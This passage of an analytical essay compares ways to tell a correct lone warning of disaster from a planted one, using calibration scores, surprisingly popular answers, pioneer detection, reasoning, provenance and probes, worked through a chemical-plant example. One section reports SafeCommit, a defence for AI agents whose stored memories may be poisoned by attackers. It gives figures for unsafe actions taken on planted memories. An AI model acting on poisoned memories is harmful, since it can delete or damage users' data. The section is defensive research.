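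Hill mentions other ways to measure stakes, such as calculating the probability of a very bad outcome using only the smallest set. The lawsuit model would then have no effect on the stakes, but a correct warning about a new kind of disaster wouldn't either. If the best-supported models of a collider rule out harm to the planet, the stakes of running it look modest, and the agent never consults the model with the black hole.

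Changing the measure of stakes makes a large difference here, though Hill writes that it makes little conceptual difference to his theory. Using the largest set lets contrived disasters count, while using the smallest excludes real ones. A set of intermediate size might limit both problems, but the agent would have to choose it before knowing the stakes, which brings back a fixed threshold for which disasters count.

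## How to tell a contrived model from a correct but unpopular one

Anyone who ranks models by confidence must first decide which claims of disaster to include. They can't decide this just by how extreme a claim is. According to *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, errors in experts' single-number forecasts have a very fat-tailed distribution, so extreme outliers are common even when nobody is trying to mislead. An estimate far from the others could be a lie, a correct warning, or an ordinary mistake.

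An invented example helps to compare six proposed tests. A company owns two chemical plants and wants to run the heater at each on setting 9, but nobody has turned either heater past 6. At each plant, nine engineers expect higher output and a tenth predicts that the tank will burst.

At the first plant, the tenth engineer is right. She knows that the contractor used faulty rods to weld the tank, and she thinks one weld has a crack that will open under the pressure at setting 9. This is the weld model. At the second plant, the tank is sound, but a competitor is paying the tenth engineer to keep output low. He has copied the usual model of the tank and added a rule that the tank bursts the first time the dial reaches 9. This is the planted model. Both models fit every reading so far.

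### Scores on questions with known answers

Roger Cooke's classical model, from the late 1980s, weights experts by how well they answer questions in their own field whose answers the analyst knows or will soon know. In one panel at the CDC, for example, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella in 2016, and the correct number was 200.

For each question, an expert gives a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile. These divide the possible answers into four ranges, which should contain 5, 45, 45 and 5 percent of the true values. If $p_i$ is the share that should fall in range $i$ and $s_i$ is the share that does, the analyst calculates

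$$2N\sum_i s_i \ln\frac{s_i}{p_i}$$

for $N$ questions. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a result at least this large by chance. With ten questions, an expert who has five true values in each of the two middle ranges scores about 0.55. An expert who has three in each middle range and four above the 95th percentile scores about 0.008.

A separate information score is higher for narrower ranges. The analyst multiplies the two scores to get each expert's weight, so an expert gains little from ranges that are too wide to be useful or so narrow that they often miss the true value.

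The evidence for this method is good. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, examined 49 studies with 530 experts and 580 questions. They set the weights using about 80 percent of each study's questions and scored the combined forecasts on the rest. Weighting by performance beat equal weighting in 42 of the 49 studies, which would happen by luck about once in 5.5 million tries. When they randomly shuffled the answers among each panel's members, the differences between experts were almost never as large as in the real panels, so some experts really are better than others at judging their own uncertainty.

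The method can also favour a minority. In some studies it gave all the weight to one expert, and it outperformed equal weighting by more in those studies than in the others.

However, the score measures how well the expert answers test questions, and the company needs to know whether his model is correct. The saboteur can answer all the test questions honestly and lie only about setting 9. If he is a competent engineer, his honest answers will increase his influence. The engineer with the weld model might score badly for reasons unrelated to welds. Colson and Cooke report in *Expert Elicitation* that fewer than a third of the experts in 33 studies up to 2015 were statistically accurate.

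Ten questions about 5th and 95th percentiles also reveal very little about how well someone judges a one-in-a-thousand chance. Colson and Cooke point out that analysts turn to experts when other data don't exist, which makes the experts' accuracy hard to check. If a disaster has no precedent, experts can only be tested on questions about other things, where the answers are known.

### Answers that are more popular than people expect

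*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposed a method that needs no track record. Each person answers a question and predicts how others will answer. The analyst then picks the answer that gets more votes than people predicted.

The main example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people say yes because it is a large, historic city, but the capital is Harrisburg. Suppose 60 percent of people say yes, and 90 percent would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital. People who know both rates, but not which case is real, will predict that between 60 and 90 percent say yes. Only 60 percent do, so "no" gets more votes than predicted and wins, although most people voted yes.

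Over 490 questions, the method made 21.3 percent fewer errors than a majority vote. It did best on state capitals, with 48 percent fewer errors, compared with 14 percent fewer on general knowledge.

Their experiment with art resembles the problem of rare disasters. Most artworks are cheap, so people who see an unfamiliar one tend to guess a low price. For a work worth \$100,000, the average art professional had a 30 percent chance of valuing it above \$30,000, but a majority vote had only a 10 percent chance. The vote was worse because it counted the same background belief once for each voter. The surprisingly popular method lowered the share of votes needed for a high valuation from 50 percent to about 25. Engineers who all start out believing that tanks rarely burst could outvote a correct warning in the same way.

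The method depends on people in the minority knowing that they are in it. People who said no to Philadelphia expected most others to disagree, while people who said yes expected agreement. Suppose the engineers at both plants start by giving a cracked weld a 5 percent chance. If the weld is cracked, 10 percent of engineers would know enough to predict a burst, and if it isn't, 0.1 percent would predict one by mistake. An engineer who has heard nothing should then expect about 0.55 percent of colleagues to predict a burst, and one who knows about the faulty rods should expect about 8.4 percent.

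| Tenth engineer | Average predicted vote for "burst" | Actual vote | Chosen answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, and expects few to agree | 1.3% | 10% | burst |
| Correct, but thinks everyone agrees | 10.5% | 10% | no burst |
| Saboteur, who predicts no votes | 0.5% | 10% | burst |

The engineer with the weld model wins with one vote in ten, unless she assumes that all her colleagues know about the rods. But the saboteur wins too, because in a panel this small an unexpected lone warning nearly always gets more votes than predicted. The method therefore works almost like a veto. To avoid this at the second plant, the company would have to ask more than about 180 engineers, so that one false vote is a small share of the total.

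Prelec and colleagues recognise that someone could manipulate the result by submitting a dishonestly low prediction. They suggest a scoring system that rewards honest answers most. This wouldn't help much here, because the saboteur would win even if he honestly predicted 10 percent, and he cares more about the competitor's money than about his score.

The method doesn't need anyone to verify the answer, so the company can use it for a disaster that has never happened. But the experiments used questions with known answers, and they don't show how well the method works when nobody on the panel knows the decisive fact.

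### Experts who attract others over time

If a lone expert is right, others may later agree. *Insurance Supervision under Climate Change* (Vansteenberghe, 2024) turns this into a rule, the Pioneers Detection Method, for insurance supervisors who need to estimate extreme losses after a sudden change in the climate. Large losses are rare, so the first insurer to suffer one may understand the new risk before the others do.

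The supervisor compares each expert's estimates with the average of everyone else's.

1. The supervisor smooths the estimates to find their trends.
2. An expert can count as a pioneer only if the gap between that expert and the others' average has narrowed since the last period.
3. The others must also have changed direction more than the expert did. Otherwise the expert is following them.
4. If $\theta_i$ is the change in the expert's direction and $\theta_{-i}$ the change in the others', the expert's score is

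$$\frac{|\theta_{-i}|}{|\theta_{-i}|+|\theta_i|}.$$

Suppose nine insurers put the yearly chance of a flood at 1 percent and the tenth insurer puts it at 4 percent. A year later the nine have moved to 2 percent and the tenth hasn't changed. Only the tenth counts as a pioneer, because the others moved toward it, so the supervisor uses 4 percent without waiting for the gap to close.

Vansteenberghe tested the rule on simulated losses with five experts, each of whom saw only their own company's claims. The table shows each method's typical error divided by that of the pioneers method.

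| Method | First period with an estimate | Seven periods later |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 6.57 | 1.18 |
| Median | 2.46 | 1.13 |
| Most pessimistic expert | 1.13 | 1.79 |

The pioneers method had the smallest error in both columns, but following the most pessimistic expert was almost as good at first. This is to be expected just after a risk has risen, when many experts haven't yet seen a large loss.

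Other assumptions favoured other methods. When losses followed a bell curve instead of a fat-tailed distribution, the mean's initial error was 58% of the pioneers method's. When 20 experts estimated the risk from their own data without a prior, the median's error was 6% to 21% of the pioneers method's. Vansteenberghe recommends the pioneers method for Bayesian experts and is more cautious about using it for other experts.

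All the simulated experts were honest and learned independently. Real experts may move towards a colleague's view because he is persuasive, and the rule would count this as confirmation. A saboteur can also fake confirmation with the help of an accomplice. If the saboteur stays at 4 percent while the accomplice moves from 1 to 1.1 percent and the other eight insurers don't move, the rule gives the saboteur all the weight.

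At the chemical plants, the test gives no answer without such tricks. The engineers learn nothing new about setting 9 while the dial stays at 6, so they have no reason to change their estimates, and the original equal weights remain. The method works only for risks that produce some losses before the worst one.

### Reasons for believing the prediction

The company could instead look at why each engineer expects a burst, much as DOE examined how AE5 had built his ground-motion model. It could also use Hansson's two tests for bare possibilities, by checking whether an opposite effect is just as plausible and whether the same disaster is just as plausible without the action.

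The planted model fails because its author gives no reason why setting 9 is more dangerous than setting 6. He could just as easily have predicted that the tank will burst if it stays at 6 for another month. The weld model passes because higher pressure puts more stress on a crack.

The philosopher Gregor Betz makes a related distinction between possibilities that someone has shown to be consistent with existing knowledge and those that nobody has yet shown to be inconsistent with it. The planted model belongs in the second group, since no one has explained how a sound tank could burst at that pressure.

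In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* (2026), the economist Charles Manski uses Nelson Goodman's example of predicting that green objects will stay green or that they will turn blue. Both predictions fit past observations. But someone who knows how colour depends on light, and who assumes that physical properties are stable, can reasonably find only the first one credible. The green-lorry model of the bridge has the same weakness as the second prediction.

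Manski also lists ways researchers claim more certainty than they have. One is "specifying assumptions to generate a predetermined conclusion", which describes the planted model exactly.

The company should apply the same standard to the majority. Suppose inspectors have X-rayed 80 of the 100 welds in the first tank and found them all sound. Without further assumptions, the share of cracked welds could be anything from 0 to 20 percent. The nine engineers reach zero by assuming that the other 20 welds are like the 80. That assumption is weak if the inspectors skipped the 20 because they were hard to reach, since those welds may also have been hard to make. Stronger assumptions give more precise but less credible conclusions, a trade-off Manski calls the "law of decreasing credibility."

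Several of the AI designs give more weight to models with short descriptions, but Manski knows of no serious foundation for believing that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true. Simplicity could even mislead the company in this example, because "it bursts at setting 9" is shorter than a theory about welding rods.

He recommends making decisions by minimax regret, which means choosing the option with the smallest worst-case shortfall from the best choice. With the stakes of the ten-model example, acting could fall short by 1,000 and refusing by only 1. One credible model of disaster is therefore enough reason to refuse, whatever its probability, so the decision depends mostly on the judgement about credibility.

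Judging whether a model is credible is partly subjective. Manski observes that even the *Oxford English Dictionary* defines "credible" circularly. A correct warning can also come from someone who can't yet explain it, such as an operator who notices that the tank sounds odd. And a saboteur can invent a mechanism. Refuting it may take specialists, as refuting Plaga's black hole scenario did.

### Where the model came from

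The company can ask who supplied each model, who paid for it and whether other groups reached the same result independently. If it finds that the competitor paid for the planted model, it has good reason to give that model less weight. This information helps with the two-worlds problem, which a server can't solve from the messages alone.

But a model with a suspicious origin can still be correct. If the competitor knew about a real crack, it would have just as much reason to publicise it. Payments are better evidence against a prediction that depends on the engineer's judgement than against one the company can check for itself.

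Agreement is useful only when it is independent. *Neutral Pivoting* (2024), a paper on combining forecasts, points out that errors caused by shared information don't shrink as more people join the crowd. If $n$ equally accurate people have errors with correlation $\rho$, their average is as reliable as that of

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent people. If the nine engineers all relied on the same inspection report and $\rho$ is 0.8, together they are worth about 1.2 independent engineers. A hundred of them would be worth about 1.25. The company should therefore be much less impressed by a nine to one majority than it would be if each engineer had examined the tank separately.

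Shared errors may not always be this serious. Cooke and colleagues cite studies of older expert panels in which large error correlations were rare. But those panels were given questions with known answers, and experts may share more blind spots about something nobody has observed.

Reviewers can test a model by its origin even when the disaster it predicts has no precedent, but they can easily misread the results. The engineer may be alone in proposing the weld model only because nobody else saw the contractor's records. A saboteur could make a planted model appear to have independent support by paying three consultancies through different intermediaries, years before the company proposes setting 9.

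### Evidence aimed at the model that blocks the action

The company could look for a fact that would show whether the lone engineer is right, instead of deciding how far to trust that engineer. *SafeCommit* (Akewar and Ranjan, 2026) applies this idea to AI agents that use stored memories to take actions such as deleting files. A memory may be out of date, or an attacker may have planted it.

The SafeCommit controller lists the possible states of the world that fit the evidence. It lets the agent act only if the action is safe in all of them, much like the unanimity rule. If the action is unsafe in some states, the controller looks for a harmless check that uses few resources and is likely to rule those states out. If no check is worth the resources, it waits, asks someone or gives up.

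For example, a stored note might say that a folder contains only temporary files. That may still be true, but it's also plausible that someone has since filled the folder with shared results. Checking who owns the folder could show which is the case, but asking the user "are you sure?" might not.

Akewar and Ranjan tested the controller in a simulation with three to six possible worlds per decision. They set a 5 percent target for the risk of dropping the true world from the list.

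| Method | Unsafe actions | Tasks completed safely |
|---|---|---|
| Act on the likeliest world | 41.2% | 58.8% |
| Require agreement, no probes | 2.5% | 44.7% |
| Check one random world, then act on the likeliest | 4.8% | 95.2% |
| Require agreement, with up to two targeted probes | 2.6% | 97.4% |

Requiring agreement without probes left more than half the tasks undone, as critics of the unanimity rule would expect. Probes removed almost all of this loss without making the agent noticeably less safe. A random probe gave most of the benefit, so having a probe mattered more than which one was chosen. The simulation made probing easy, because every probe gave a correct answer and the experimenters knew which actions were safe. Akewar and Ranjan present the simulation as a test of the mechanism, not as evidence about real agents.

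When attackers had planted false memories, acting on the most likely world was unsafe 62.5 percent of the time, because these memories often looked better supported than the truth. Targeted probes reduced that rate to 3.9 percent.

In another experiment, researchers left the true world off the list in about 10 percent of decisions, and unsafe actions rose from 2.6 to 10.1 percent. If the rate for the other decisions stayed the same, about three-quarters of the decisions where it was missing ended in an unsafe action. Trimming a correct minority model has the same effect, because no one designs a probe for a possibility that is no longer on the list.

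At the first plant, the obvious probe is to X-ray the remaining 20 welds. The X-rays reveal the crack, and the nine engineers change their minds. At the second plant, no harmless probe can produce evidence against the planted model, so under the unanimity rule that model would block the action forever.

An agent that weighs its models can do better. Suppose the company gives a 1 percent chance to a burst at the second plant before inspecting the welds. Cracks that an X-ray would find 95 percent of the time account for 0.99 of that percentage point, and the bare claim that the tank will burst accounts for the other 0.01. If the X-rays show no cracks, the chance of a burst falls to

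$$\frac{0.0099 \times 0.05 + 0.0001}{0.99 + 0.0099 \times 0.05 + 0.0001} \approx 0.0006.$$

That is below the threshold of 1 in 1,001 from the ten-model example, so the company can turn the dial. The probe did not affect the planted model, but it removed most of the other reasons to expect a burst.

Probes also take time, and waiting is safe only if the status quo is safe. The company can leave the dial at 6 while it inspects the welds. TEPCO also asked for more research, but kept its reactors running in the meantime.

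### What a patient saboteur can pass

The table compares the two models. Its last column covers a disaster with no precedent.

| Test | Weld model | Planted model | If nothing similar has happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores on known questions | depends on her general skill | passes if he answers honestly | only unrelated questions |
| Surprising popularity | passes if she expects to be alone | passes in a small panel | usable, but unproven |
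| Later convergence | no result | passes with an accomplice | unavailable until new evidence arrives |
| Reasons | passes | fails, unless he invents a mechanism | usable |
| Origin | honest, but unsupported | passes if he hides the payments | usable |
| Probes | X-ray finds the crack | no probe can refute it | usable if the model predicts earlier signs |

A saboteur can pass most of these tests by behaving well until the decision that matters, or by recruiting help. He will find it much harder to deceive the company if it both examines his reasons and tests his specific claim. The company can dismiss the planted model as a bare possibility if he gives no mechanism, and if he claims that the tank has a cracked weld, it can X-ray the weld.

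To pass both tests, someone planting a contrived model needs a believable mechanism that leaves no trace before the disaster. Plaga's scenario had such a mechanism, so physicists had to look for an error in the calculation. A correct model might also describe a danger that gives no warning. If specialists can't find an error in such a model and nobody can think of a safe way to probe it, these tests can't show whether it is planted or correct. The company then has to decide using only its prior credence in that kind of mechanism.
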